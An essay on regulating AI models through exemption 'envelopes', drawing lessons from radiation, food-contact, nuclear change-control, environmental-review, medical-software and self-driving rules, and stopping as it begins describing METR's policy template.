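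Radiation specialists usually assume that the risk of a fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, by about 5% per sievert. On that assumption, a dose of 10 microsieverts carries a risk of one in two million, half the annual risk that British nuclear regulators treat as broadly acceptable. Nobody can observe an effect that small, so specialists extrapolate it from people who received far larger doses, such as survivors of the atomic bombs. The lowest part of the dose-response curve is therefore an assumption even in radiation safety.

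Regulators then work out how much radioactivity a material can contain before someone near it could receive the dose. But according to the IAEA, some of its published values are valid only for solids, and it has no similar values for liquids, gases or objects with contaminated surfaces. A company with a slightly radioactive liquid therefore can't use the value for a solid.

Dose limits are higher for natural radioactivity. In Northern Ireland, the legal schedule *Work not required to be notified under regulation 5* sets conditions under which employers need not notify the authorities of work with radiation. For people other than employees, one condition is a yearly dose of at most 10 microsieverts from artificial radioactive substances, or 1,000 from natural ones. The risk per microsievert is the same, so biology can't explain the factor of 100. A strict limit on natural radioactivity would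 bring many ordinary materials under regulation.

The British government guidance *Scope of and exemptions from the radioactive substances legislation* bases one of its limits on natural levels of radioactivity. The limit for natural decay chains in solids is 1 becquerel (one radioactive decay per second) per gram, which is near the upper end of what soils around the world contain. The figure came from the IAEA's *Application of the Concepts of Exclusion, Exemption and Clearance*, which the agency has since replaced. An AI envelope could use a similar baseline and exempt models that add nothing to what people can already do with a search engine. This baseline would be less stable than one based on soil, because the tools available to the public change every few months.

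### From an accident dose to a quantity of uranium

The US Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for nuclear laboratories and weapons plants. Its standard DOE-STD-1027 (DOE, 2018) sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories from 1, the most dangerous, to 3. A facility that holds less radioactive material than the Category 3 threshold is exempt from the federal rules that require a documented safety analysis. The first check is deliberately simple, so that a facility manager can do it quickly without detailed calculations.

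DOE starts from a dose of 10 rem, or 0.1 sieverts, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accepts for workers who re-enter a facility after an accident. It then calculates how much material a building would have to hold for a release to give that dose to a person 30 metres away. It does this for five routes of exposure: breathing the material in, eating contaminated vegetables, drinking contaminated water, standing near the source, and standing in a cloud of radioactive gas. DOE uses the smallest of the five quantities as the threshold.

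For inhalation, the threshold quantity is

Q = D / (R × X × B × K)

where D is the accepted dose, R is the fraction of the material that gets into the air, X describes how much the plume has spread out by 30 metres, B is the breathing rate, and K is the dose from each becquerel inhaled. X is 0.072 seconds per cubic metre and B is 0.00033 cubic metres per second. Multiplied together, they mean that the person inhales about one part in 42,000 of whatever escapes.

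For uranium-238, the threshold in DOE's table is 15.3 curies, a curie being 37 billion becquerels. The steps can be followed from the building to the lungs:

| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Material in the building | | 5.66 × 10¹¹ becquerels |
| Escapes into the air | 1 in 1,000 | 5.66 × 10⁸ becquerels |
| Inhaled at 30 metres | 1 in 42,000 | about 13,600 becquerels |
| Dose received | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ sieverts per becquerel | 0.1 sieverts |

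The last factor, which DOE's threshold implies, comes from models of how the body absorbs and retains uranium. International committees have refined these models over decades.

The threshold for uranium-238 is 15.3 curies, which weighs about 45 tonnes because the isotope is only weakly radioactive. The threshold for actinium-227 is 2.45 milligrams. The two limits differ by a factor of almost 20 billion by weight but only 86 in curies, so regulators can avoid most of the difficulty in setting a limit by measuring the right quantity.

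DOE builds in margins by ignoring radioactive decay and assuming that the person stays in the middle of the plume for the entire release. For the food route, it assumes that the person eats vegetables from a contaminated crop for 60 days. When a facility needs a closer study to settle its category, analysts must consider accidents as if there were no preventive or protective controls. Inability arguments for AI also do not rely on controls.

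The 10 rem dose is not conservative. It is 10,000 times the IAEA's 10 microsieverts and, at 5% per sievert, carries about a 1 in 200 chance of a fatal cancer. The exemption is defensible mainly because only an accident would cause such a dose, and only to people close by. Exempt facilities also still have some safety obligations. The regulation's quality assurance requirements apply to all DOE nuclear facilities, including those below Category 3, according to the text reproduced by the website CustomsMobile. A good-practice document from EFCOG, a group of DOE contractors, calls for facilities below the threshold to document a hazard analysis, with less detail where the hazards are smaller.

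### Mixtures, chain reactions and changes of form

A building usually contains several radioactive substances. Suppose it holds 40 curies of caesium-137, for which the limit is 61.9, and 145 curies of cobalt-60, for which the limit is 290. Each is below its own limit, but DOE requires the operator to divide each quantity by its limit and add the results, which gives 0.65 + 0.50 = 1.15. The total is above 1, so the exemption does not apply. A deployment envelope could use a similar sum to stop a developer from approaching every limit at once, but only if the hazards add up.

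A limit based on one hazard can be far too high for another. Based on dose alone, a facility could hold 6.7 tonnes of uranium-235 before reaching Category 3. But uranium-235 can also sustain a chain reaction, and the limit for that hazard is 700 grams when the uranium is mixed with water, nearly 10,000 times lower. Calculating the dose from inhaled dust would not reveal this hazard, so DOE checks for chain reactions separately. Anyone who sets a limit on AI models based on one kind of harm has to ask whether another mechanism would require a far lower limit.

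The physical form of a material can matter as much as the quantity. In DOE's example, the limit for phosphorus-32 is about 12 curies if half of it could escape into the air. In a solid or a water-based solution, only about 1% might escape, and the limit could rise 50-fold to 600 curies, as long as direct radiation didn't set a lower one. The closest counterpart in AI is the deployment setting, although a customer can probably give a model new tools more easily than a laboratory can accidentally make a solution flammable again.

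Operators can also leave some material out of the count. Sealed sources are exempt if they have passed heat, impact and similar tests, but the operator must keep records showing that each one still meets the standard. Smoke detectors and similar products are exempt until somebody takes the radioactive source out. An operator can count two buildings separately only if a fire in one can't bring down the other and they share no ventilation system or process piping. Without that condition, an operator could split a large inventory into small exempt ones. An AI developer could similarly try to divide a dangerous task among several exempt systems.

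Under the standard, a facility that gained its exemption through closer study may need to be reassessed after a new activity, a larger inventory, a different container or a new source of heat nearby is introduced. DOE must approve any decision based on such study that moves a facility below Category 3.

The thresholds have needed corrections, and regulators can disagree about which version applies even when the physics is settled. In a change notice to the 1992 version of the standard, DOE raised one threshold from 0.00022 to 0.0059 grams, a factor of about 27. The old threshold was too strict, but an equally large error in the other direction would have exempted facilities that needed analysis. The 2018 revision recalculated the thresholds with newer estimates of dose. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE that runs the weapons plants, had already been using its own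 recalculated values since 2011. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal watchdog, objected to a rule that lets sites categorise facilities in a way merely "consistent with" a DOE standard. Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, reports that the board expected inconsistent results.

### Half a part per billion

Small amounts of the chemicals in packaging and factory equipment can get into food. American law treats these chemicals as food additives, which normally need an extensive safety review. In *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles* (1995), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created an exemption for substances that make up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet. For someone who eats and drinks three kilograms a day, the limit is 1.5 micrograms.

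The food packaging industry had wanted a looser rule. A plastics trade association had petitioned the FDA to exempt any substance that did not show up in liquids that imitate food when tested with methods able to detect at least 50 parts per billion, unless there was evidence of a significant risk. Such a limit is flawed because it depends on the sensitivity of an instrument, not on harm. Other proposals varied widely. Food Safety Magazine reports that in 1987 scientists outside the agency considered a practical threshold between one part per trillion and five parts per billion, a 5,000-fold range.

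FDA scientists chose a threshold for untested substances by assuming that any such substance would turn out to cause cancer. They compared the potencies of 477 chemicals known to cause cancer in animals, using the dose that gives cancer to half of the test animals. The potencies formed a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale. At 0.5 parts per billion, most of the 477 would pose a lifetime cancer risk below one in a million, even to someone who ate the substance every day for life.

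The agency stated its assumptions that the 477 chemicals were representative of all carcinogens, including undiscovered ones, and that an untested chemical was very unlikely to be both carcinogenic and far more potent than usual. It never claimed certainty, because some known carcinogens are more dangerous than the threshold allows for. But it could estimate how often a dangerous chemical would pass its screen, and designers of AI envelopes can't yet make a comparable estimate.

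Toxic effects other than cancer generally require higher doses. In 18,000 studies of single large doses in rats and mice, all the toxic effects occurred above 1,000 parts per billion. In two-year studies of 220 chemicals, only five, all pesticides, had effects below that level, and none had effects below 100 parts per billion. The cancer threshold is therefore at least 200 times lower than any level at which these studies found other toxic effects.

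Industry objected to how the agency summarised the potencies, and one commenter wanted it to use the average harmful dose of the 477 carcinogens instead of the most typical one. Suppose nine carcinogens have a harmful dose of 1 unit and a tenth, very weak one has a harmful dose of 1,000. The average is about 101, so a threshold based on it would be about 100 times looser than one based on the typical dose, although nine of the ten chemicals are just as dangerous. The agency rejected the average for this reason. Averaging the test scores of AI models would be similarly misleading if one unusual model dominated the result.

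### What the food exemption leaves out

The exemption doesn't cover substances already shown to cause cancer, however little of them reaches food, because American law deems any carcinogenic additive unsafe. An untested chemical can therefore be exempt at a level where a proven carcinogen of the same potency is not, which gives companies some reason not to test. The FDA can limit this problem by checking whether an untested chemical's structure resembles those of known carcinogens. An AI envelope would create the same incentive if it exempted models with no evidence of dangerous skills without specifying how hard the developer had to look for it.

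Companies also have to apply to the FDA, whose staff decide whether a use qualifies after a shorter review than usual. In its guidance, the FDA asks for the temperature, the type of food, the length of contact and whether the article will be used more than once, along with data for estimating how much of the substance ends up in the diet. Suppose that packaging releases 8 parts per billion of a chemical into the food it touches, and that it touches 5% of a person's diet. The concentration in the whole diet is then 0.4 parts per billion, and the use qualifies. If the packaging became popular and touched 10% of the diet, the concentration would be 0.8 parts per billion, and the use would not qualify.

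The agency's reasons for making the decisions itself apply quite directly to AI. Experts can disagree about such estimates, for example about what to assume when a test detects nothing, so a small group of reviewers should be more consistent than hundreds of companies. The agency also learns what industry is using, which helps if a danger emerges later. The companies benefit too, because the decision binds the agency, so they can sell their products without fear of enforcement.

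Industry also asked the agency to exempt whole classes of chemicals after reviewing one or two examples. The agency refused, because related chemicals can move into food at different rates and can differ greatly in toxicity. In one group of 75 dioxins, for example, toxicity depends on the number and position of the chlorine atoms. A developer who wants an exemption for a whole family of AI models after analysing one of them is making a similar request, with less knowledge of what the members have in common.

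For additives that people already eat directly, the agency set a different limit, 1% of the acceptable daily intake. It worried mainly that one substance might gain many exemptions. Ten uses at 1% each would take up a tenth of the acceptable intake, even though each use looked trivial by itself. An envelope applied to one AI deployment at a time has the same weakness if thousands of exempt deployments share a flaw.

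An exemption applies to any manufacturer that uses the substance in the same way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), FDA must keep a public list of the exempt substances, their specific uses and any limitations. The list, *Threshold of Regulation (TOR) Exemptions*, was up to date as of April 2026, more than 30 years after the rule. FDA can revoke an exemption and announce the revocation afterwards, and companies can then submit data to have the exemption reinstated.

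Those 30 years are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. If one exempt substance were ten times as risky as intended and all 330 million Americans ate it for life, it would cause at most 3,300 cancers over about 75 years, or 44 a year. Nobody would notice those among well over a million new cases annually. The case for the threshold's safety therefore depends almost entirely on whether it was derived correctly.

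### The threshold of toxicological concern

The FDA declined to set higher limits for chemicals that seemed less dangerous, such as those that don't damage genes, until it had better data. Toxicologists have extended the idea into the "threshold of toxicological concern", a safe intake for an untested chemical based on data from tested ones with broadly similar structures.

In a simple version, scientists collect animal studies of 600 chemicals and record the highest daily dose of each that caused no observed harm. They rank the doses from lowest to highest and take the one 5% of the way up the list, so about 30 of the chemicals have a lower dose. They then divide that dose by a safety factor of 100, because people may be more sensitive than the animals and some people are more sensitive than others. If the dose is 0.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the threshold for a person who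 weighs 60 kilograms is 0.12 milligrams a day.

The low percentile only partly protects against an unlucky choice of chemical. An untested chemical 20 times as toxic as the one at the 5% mark would have a safety factor of only 5. Toxicologists therefore exclude groups that are extremely potent or for which the database is a poor guide. The usual exclusions include metals, proteins and some exceptionally potent carcinogens, such as the aflatoxins that moulds produce. Without these exclusions, the most toxic chemicals would receive the same limit as ordinary ones.

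### Lists of hazardous chemicals

Two American rules, on process safety and on risk management, require hazard analysis at plants that hold more than a stated quantity of certain chemicals. An inspector can easily check such a rule. But it only works if the list contains the chemicals that cause accidents, because a plant can hold any amount of an unlisted chemical without triggering the requirement.

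Chemicals that react violently are especially hard to list. A substance may be stable in a cool, clean tank but explode when somebody heats it, confines it or mixes it with the wrong substance, so the hazard depends on the process as much as on the chemical. In 2002 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, studied serious accidents of this type and found that many involved chemicals that neither rule listed. The ammonium nitrate fertiliser that exploded at a depot in West, Texas, in 2013 was not on either list.

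Ammonium nitrate had caused disastrous explosions for decades, so its omission was not due to a lack of scientific knowledge, and a better method of calculating thresholds would not have prevented it. An envelope that lists dangerous capabilities and exempts everything else could fail in the same way. It would be safer to list what is exempt and require full analysis of anything unfamiliar, as the FDA does with packaging.

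### What made these numbers derivable

The radiation and food limits depend on measurable quantities that have a fairly stable relation to harm. A curie of caesium-137 does the same damage today as it did in 1992, and DOE revised its thresholds because estimates of the dose improved. A limit on training compute, however, goes out of date as algorithms improve. Compute is also more like the weight of a radioactive material than its activity, because two models trained with the same amount of compute may differ greatly in what they can do. Test scores are closer to a measure of potency, but nobody has a curve that converts a score on a hacking test into an expected number of disasters.

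An AI regulator would also have far fewer tested cases to work from than the FDA, which had 477 carcinogens and thousands of other studies. By the 3/n rule, the regulator would have to fully analyze about 3,000 representative models, and find none dangerous, to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 exempt models was dangerous. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took four person-months. At that rate, 3,000 analyses would take 1,000 person-years. By the time the regulator finished, developers would be releasing models unlike those in the sample.

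Radiation and packaging chemicals also don't have users who are trying to defeat the limit. When DOE's analysts decide which human errors are plausible, they consider many motives "short of intent to cause harm". Excluding intent to harm from an AI analysis would leave out terrorists and criminals, who account for much of the danger. An attacker looks for an exempt model that is good at the task, so a limit that holds for 95% of models gives little protection if the other 5% are easy to find.

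The FDA assumed that untested chemicals caused cancer and limited how much of them people would eat. A designer of AI envelopes could still borrow this reasoning by assuming that an exempt model will turn out to be dangerous, then restricting its tools and permissions until it could do little damage. The approach works for chemicals because a tiny dose of a typical carcinogen carries a tiny risk. It could also work for a model that can only look up parcels, because the contents of the database limit the worst possible outcome, but it would not work for a model that answers open questions in biology, where one good answer to the wrong person might do serious harm.

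## Screening rules for changes and activities in other industries

A quantity limit caps how much of something a company may hold. AI developers more often need to know whether they may change something that has already passed an analysis, such as by updating a model or giving it a new tool. Nuclear operators and makers of medical software follow rules for such changes. American environmental law exempts some kinds of activity from detailed review, and carmakers state the conditions under which a car may drive itself.

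### Changes to a nuclear plant

An American nuclear plant's licence depends on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its designers considered. Operators constantly change equipment and procedures, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would struggle to approve every change in advance. Since 1962, section 50.59 of its regulations has let operators decide which changes need approval.

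The operator starts with a screening. In eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text of the rule, a modification counts as a change only if it affects a function in the plant's design, the way the plant performs that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. Repainting an office does none of these. If a change could have an adverse effect, the operator writes an evaluation that asks whether it would:

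- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or the consequences of an accident already in the report (two questions)
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction in important safety equipment (two questions)
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result (two questions)
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material (one question)
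- depart from the methods of calculation that the report relies on (one question)

If any answer is yes, the operator must apply for a licence amendment, and members of the public can request a hearing. If every answer is no, the operator goes ahead without an amendment. It keeps the written evaluation and, at least every 24 months, sends the NRC a short description of these changes with a summary of each evaluation.

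According to *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014), operators carried out about 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor each year, or about 49,000 a year nationwide. The regulator could have closely reviewed only a small fraction of them, so the rule saves a great deal of work.

But the rule exempts less than a deployment envelope would. Under the industry guidance that the NRC endorses, operators should establish through engineering work that a change is safe before they turn to the eight questions. The questions only determine whether the regulator must approve the change. An operator that answers no to all eight avoids the regulator's review but has still done its own safety analysis, which an envelope would also waive.

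### The San Onofre steam generators

In 2010 and 2011, Southern California Edison replaced the four steam generators at its San Onofre plant, a project expected to cost about $680 million. A steam generator is a large heat exchanger. Hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives a turbine. The tubes also keep radioactive material from escaping. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350 and weighed 23.6 tons more than the old one.

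The company's screening identified three issues for evaluation, all concerning methods of calculation, such as a switch from one stress analysis program to another. The company marked the first seven questions "N/A" and answered no to the eighth. It sought amendments for some related technical specifications, but not for the replacement itself.

In January 2012, one of the new generators leaked after 11 months of operation. More than 100 tubes in that reactor's generators had worn against each other, and eight later failed pressure tests. The company estimated that the leak gave the public a dose of about 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the yearly limit. But it never restarted either reactor, and in June 2013 announced that it was retiring both.

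The inspector general examined how the NRC had checked the company's work. In 2009 a team of three inspectors had reviewed the screening as one of 35 items. Two had qualified about 14 months earlier, and the third was still in training. The inspector assigned to the steam generators recalled spending two or three days on them, and the team found no problems. When the inspector general's staff later compared the screening with the plant's safety report, they found at least 14 changes in calculation methods that the screening didn't list. They concluded there was "no assurance" that the NRC had been right to accept the replacement without an amendment.

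*Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), written by NRC managers, is less critical of the operator. It attributes the wear to a design error that made conditions inside the generators harsher than expected. Nobody had recognised the error when the operator did its screening, so the screening could not have taken it into account. The NRC cited the operator for failing to verify the design, a violation of low to moderate safety significance, but found only a minor violation of section 50.59, because the operator had justified the new stress program under the wrong clause. The inspectors saw "no reasonable likelihood" that this change would have needed approval, and their follow-up inspections supported the operator's conclusion that it didn't need an amendment. Dapas and colleagues judged the rule adequate even for replacements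 this large.

It is unclear whether a full review would have caught the error. A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office told the inspector general that the design was fundamentally flawed and that the agency would not have approved it. The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight* quotes a former regional official calling the generators "basically unlicensable". These are judgments in hindsight, and the agency's reviewers would have had to find a modelling error that both the manufacturer and the operator had missed. Since 1989, 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under section 50.59, and six had done so after an amendment. San Onofre is only one of the 53, and six plants are too few for a useful comparison.

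The two reviews address different questions, so they disagree less than they seem to. The managers explain why the tubes wore out, while the inspector general asks whether anyone could rely on the NRC's check. The company could have filled in every form correctly and still installed the same flawed generators. Likewise, an AI developer could correctly apply an envelope's limits to a test score that is too low because the testers didn't try hard enough. So an envelope needs a separate check on the measurements that go into it.

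Inspectors also concentrated on the changes that operators had already flagged. At the national average rates, a plant with two reactors would produce about 2,850 screenings and 30 evaluations in the three years between inspections. The 2009 team looked at eight evaluations, or about one in four, and 15 changes that the company had screened out, or about one in 190. An issue that the operator leaves out of the screening never reaches the evaluation. AI regulators who inspect exempt systems should therefore spend much of their time on cases where the developer reported nothing of interest.

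### Changing the method along with the plant

The eighth question, about methods of calculation, matters because if an operator changes a pump and the program that calculates the pump's effects at the same time, a reassuring result could come from either change. In 1997 NRC staff said that comparing results from two different methods was not a valid basis for a decision under section 50.59. According to NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a 2026 proposal, they wanted the operator to use one valid method to analyse the plant both before and after the change.

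The same rule would help with AI. Suppose last year's model scored 25% on a hacking test, and this year's model scores 20% on a new test. The new model may be weaker, or the new test may be harder. A developer that still has the old model can find out by running both models on both tests with equally strong elicitation. This takes little work compared with a full safety analysis.

The rule accepts a switch to another method only if the NRC has approved that method for the "intended application". Inspectors closed the matter of San Onofre's switch between stress programs because the NRC had approved the new program for similar applications at other plants. The inspector general objected that approval for a similar application isn't approval for the intended one. The objection probably had little practical importance here, because the operator reported that the two programs agreed to within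 1% in sample calculations. It would matter more if a developer used an AI test that researchers had validated on chatbots to exempt an agent that can run code.

The 2026 proposal would relax the restriction on methods. Operators could ask the NRC to approve their process for checking computer models, including how they test the models against data and estimate uncertainty. They could then adopt new methods under that process without separate approval. The agency argues that the present rule discourages operators from using better tools. AI testing changes much faster than reactor modelling, so an AI regulator would have an even stronger reason to approve a testing process instead of a fixed list of tests. The regulator would also need staff who can judge the quality of the process itself, however well its written description reads.

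### Many minimal increases

Section 50.59 allows a change that causes no more than a minimal increase in risk. Operators must compare each change with a safety report that already includes earlier changes, so many minimal increases can add up to a large one. The same can happen with a series of small updates to an AI model.

The moving baseline is useful because a new valve has to work with the pumps in the plant today, not those that were there in 1983. An analyst should therefore study the plant as it is but add up the increases since the last full review. Alternatively, each change could be allowed to use up at most a tenth of the margin that remains below a fixed ceiling. Ten changes that each used the full tenth would leave 35% of the original margin, and no number of changes could exceed the ceiling.

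The moving baseline also requires an accurate safety report. Operators must update the report periodically, and NRC project managers are supposed to review each update within 90 days. The inspector general checked 21 recent updates and found that managers had reviewed five on time, seven late but within a year, and nine after more than a year. Two project managers called the reviews a low priority. At San Onofre, NRC staff noticed that the report didn't reflect many changes to the steam generators over 25 years.

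Dapas and colleagues found a related weakness in the industry guidance. One sentence could mislead an operator into comparing a revised calculation method with the previous revision instead of the version in the safety report. Several revisions could each look equivalent to the last while the results drifted away from those of the original method. The sentence hadn't caused the problems at San Onofre, but the NRC decided to warn operators about it.

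The 2026 proposal could give "minimal" a numerical meaning. Operators could show that an increase is minimal by estimating how often a reactor's core would be damaged and how often a large early release of radioactive material would follow. They would need a risk model that the NRC had already accepted for another purpose, and would have to preserve safety margins and backup protections. Numbers would make it easier to add up the effects of many small changes, but an error in the risk model would affect the estimates for all of them. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency's chairman hoped to have a final rule before the commission around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

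Operators would gain this flexibility while the NRC is losing experienced staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks". A regulator that spot-checks exempt changes relies heavily on such people to recognise what a screening has left out.

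### Categorical exclusions and the Macondo well

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires American federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions, including decisions to issue permits. An agency writes an environmental impact statement if the effects could be significant, or a shorter environmental assessment if it isn't sure. It can also establish a categorical exclusion by declaring that a category of actions normally has no significant effects, individually or cumulatively. Actions in that category then need neither document.

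Agencies must take public comments before they create an exclusion. Each time they use one, they must check for "extraordinary circumstances", meaning features of the case that could make its effects significant. If there are any, the exclusion doesn't apply. The agency answers this screening question, whereas under section 50.59 the company does.

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 crew members and caused an enormous oil spill from BP's Macondo well, under almost 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service, the agency then in charge of offshore drilling, had applied a categorical exclusion to BP's exploration plan. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* counts four environmental reviews that covered the well: two full impact statements, an environmental assessment and the exclusion. The agency seems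 to have followed its own procedure, but it used the exclusion for the first step that involved drilling.

The earlier reviews covered much larger decisions, such as a national leasing programme and the sale of a bundle of leases. Agencies may rely on broad reviews like these to avoid repeating analysis, a practice called tiering. The Council on Environmental Quality is the White House office that oversees NEPA. Its *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010) accepts tiering in general and describes the Service's reviews as extensive. But it also describes the process as opaque, and calls on agencies to test their assumptions independently and carry information forward from one review to the next.

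An outside commentary, Legal Planet's *New NEPA procedures for offshore drilling* (2010), was harsher, calling the spill analysis in the earlier stages cursory and over-optimistic. It notes that BP's separate spill response plan considered a much larger catastrophe. The exclusion therefore relied on an analysis that was more optimistic than BP's own emergency plan. An AI developer could make the same mistake if the staff who decide on exemptions never read what its security team has written about the worst case.

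The exclusions were also old. The agency's successor, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), dates them to the 1980s, when most offshore wells were in much shallower water. The Council on Environmental Quality recommended reviewing the exclusions because deepwater drilling had become more complex and risky, though it did not judge whether the individual analyses were adequate. It also asked for analysis of unlikely but catastrophic spills.

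Suppose, with invented figures, that companies had drilled 3,000 wells, only 60 of them in deep water, without a catastrophic spill. By the 3/n rule, the chance of such a spill is below one in 1,000 for an average well. For deepwater wells alone, the rule only shows that it is below one in 20. An exclusion based on all 3,000 wells would look well supported, but the agency would have little evidence about the wells it should worry about most. The same problem could arise with a category such as "customer-service assistant" if most of its past members could only answer questions and the newest ones can issue refunds and edit accounts.

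The check for extraordinary circumstances should catch such cases, but the law gave the agency at most 30 days to decide on an exploration plan. An impact statement needs a draft, a public comment period and a final version, so the agency could hardly have finished one in time. A deadline this short makes the exception hard to use even when an official sees a reason to. The council recommended removing the deadline.

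A full environmental review might have improved preparations for a large spill, but it might not have prevented the blowout, because such reviews examine an activity's effects on the environment rather than the engineering of a particular well. The exclusion was probably a mistake in any case, because it removed the last chance to review the specific well's environmental effects.

The Department of the Interior restricted offshore use of exclusions after the council's report (Oil & Gas Journal, *DOI curbs use of CXs offshore in wake of CEQ report*), but exclusions in general have remained popular. When the Department of the Interior (2026) removed most of its NEPA procedures from its regulations, it kept the provisions on exclusions to avoid uncertainty about whether existing ones were still valid.

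National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* reports that the NRC added exclusions to its list, effective April 2026, after spending years reviewing its past actions and environmental documents. The new exclusions waive environmental assessments but not safety requirements. Several apply only to work in "previously disturbed areas", a condition that an inspector can largely check by looking at the site. An AI envelope would benefit from more conditions that are this easy to check.

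### Medical software that may change as planned

Makers of AI medical software often want to retrain it on new data. A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new FDA submission, which can take months. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

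The FDA expects the plan to have three parts. The first describes the planned modifications, such as retraining on images from additional scanners. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, and testing and releasing each new version. It also states the results each version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. The FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer makes any of the changes. If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A change that the plan doesn't describe goes through the usual process.

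One early example is Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff who aren't ultrasound specialists capture usable images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in 2020, before the new law, along with a plan for later modifications. The software's task is narrow and experts can judge the images, so checking whether an update has made it worse is much easier than for a general-purpose AI model.

Suppose a plan for a diagnostic program requires 95% confidence that the program detects at least 90% of cases. A retrained version detects 92% of the cases in a test. If the test includes 1,000 patients with the disease, the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is about 90.3%, and the version passes. With 200 such patients, the lower end is about 88.2%, and the version fails with the same score. A plan therefore has to specify the size of the test as well as the score.

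A screening rule should also limit the number of attempts at passing its test. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a manufacturer that independently tries 20 such versions has a 64% chance that at least one passes. AI developers also train many candidate versions, so an envelope that counts only the final test would have the same flaw. Recording every attempt would let an inspector spot the problem, and testing the final candidate on fresh data would reduce it.

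Such a plan still requires safety analysis. The manufacturer does much of it in advance and then tests every version, so the FDA can predict fairly well what it has approved. Retraining may make an ultrasound program worse at finding hearts, but it won't add unrelated abilities such as writing malware. A developer could write a similar plan for a general-purpose model, but its tests would have to look for dangerous abilities that nobody intended to add.

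### The conditions in which a car may drive itself

An automated driving system has an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which its manufacturer designed it to work. These conditions usually include road types, speeds, weather and time of day, and sometimes a map of permitted streets. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, for example, launched in the United States for use on certain highways in daylight at up to 40 miles per hour.

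Conditions change during a journey, so the car has to detect when it is about to leave its domain. A map can show that a highway ends in two miles, and a sensor can detect rain, but ice or unusual roadworks are harder to recognise. The warning also has to come early, because at 40 miles per hour a car travels about 180 metres in the ten seconds that a distracted driver might need to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system has to stop the car by itself. Systems without a human driver must always be able to do this, and engineers call the result a minimal risk condition.

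A stated domain doesn't help much if the system still works outside it. In 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance on drove under a truck that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had not designed Autopilot for roads with crossing traffic, but drivers could switch it on there. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, and listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads as a contributing factor. Tesla held that the driver remained responsible, which may be a fair way to assign blame but didn't prevent Autopilot from operating on a road it wasn't designed for.

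Stopping can also cause harm. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The car was still within its permitted area, but an AI agent that loses its exemption halfway through a task could also cause harm by stopping, for instance by leaving a company's customer records half moved from one database to another. An envelope should state what happens to work in progress when an exit condition takes effect.

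A driving system can automatically detect many of the times it leaves its operating limits, and an AI deployment could do the same for some of its own limits. Software can block a new tool until somebody confirms that the envelope covers it, or count the running copies of a model. It can't easily detect that a customer has started to use a writing assistant to plan chemical purchases, so somebody has to review samples of actual use to check limits of this kind.

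### Which features seem to matter

The medical plans probably have the clearest rules for when a change falls outside the plan, because each version must pass a test with a stated result. The term "extraordinary circumstances" is much vaguer, but it can cover dangers that nobody thought to list. A good envelope would combine definite limits with a general duty to stop and ask when something looks unusual. The developer needs time to act on that duty, and the 30-day limit on offshore decisions hardly allowed enough.

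Written records let the inspector general's staff find the 14 missing methods at San Onofre by comparing two documents, but only after the reactors had shut down. The reports that operators sent every two years hadn't helped much, because few people read them promptly. An AI regulator might learn more by having experts closely examine a small random sample of exemption files than by collecting every file when nobody reads them.

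There is little evidence that any of these features prevents accidents. San Onofre, Macondo and the Tesla and Cruise crashes are single cases that attracted attention because something went wrong. The tens of thousands of nuclear screenings a year don't settle the matter, since most of those changes would have been harmless under any rule. A proper test would be to analyse a random sample of exempt changes in full and count how many should not have been exempt. The same test would work for AI systems, and a regulator could start it in the first year of an envelope.

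## Exemptions in AI developers' published policies

AI developers have already published rules about when a model needs less analysis. Under most of these rules, the developer runs some simple tests and skips the more demanding ones if the model scores low. Others exempt a new version that differs little from a model the developer has already studied. Some testing almost always comes first, so these rules exempt less than a deployment envelope would. But few of them limit the deployment setting, so they are looser in that respect.

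### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's template comes closest to an envelope. It is an undated draft for companies to adapt, not a rule that anyone has to follow. A developer who adopts it declares its models safe to develop and deploy, at least with respect to catastrophic risk, as long as three conditions hold:

- the models score below a general capability threshold, which places them behind the frontier of early 2024
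- they score well below leading models and human experts on tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research
- the developer has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data

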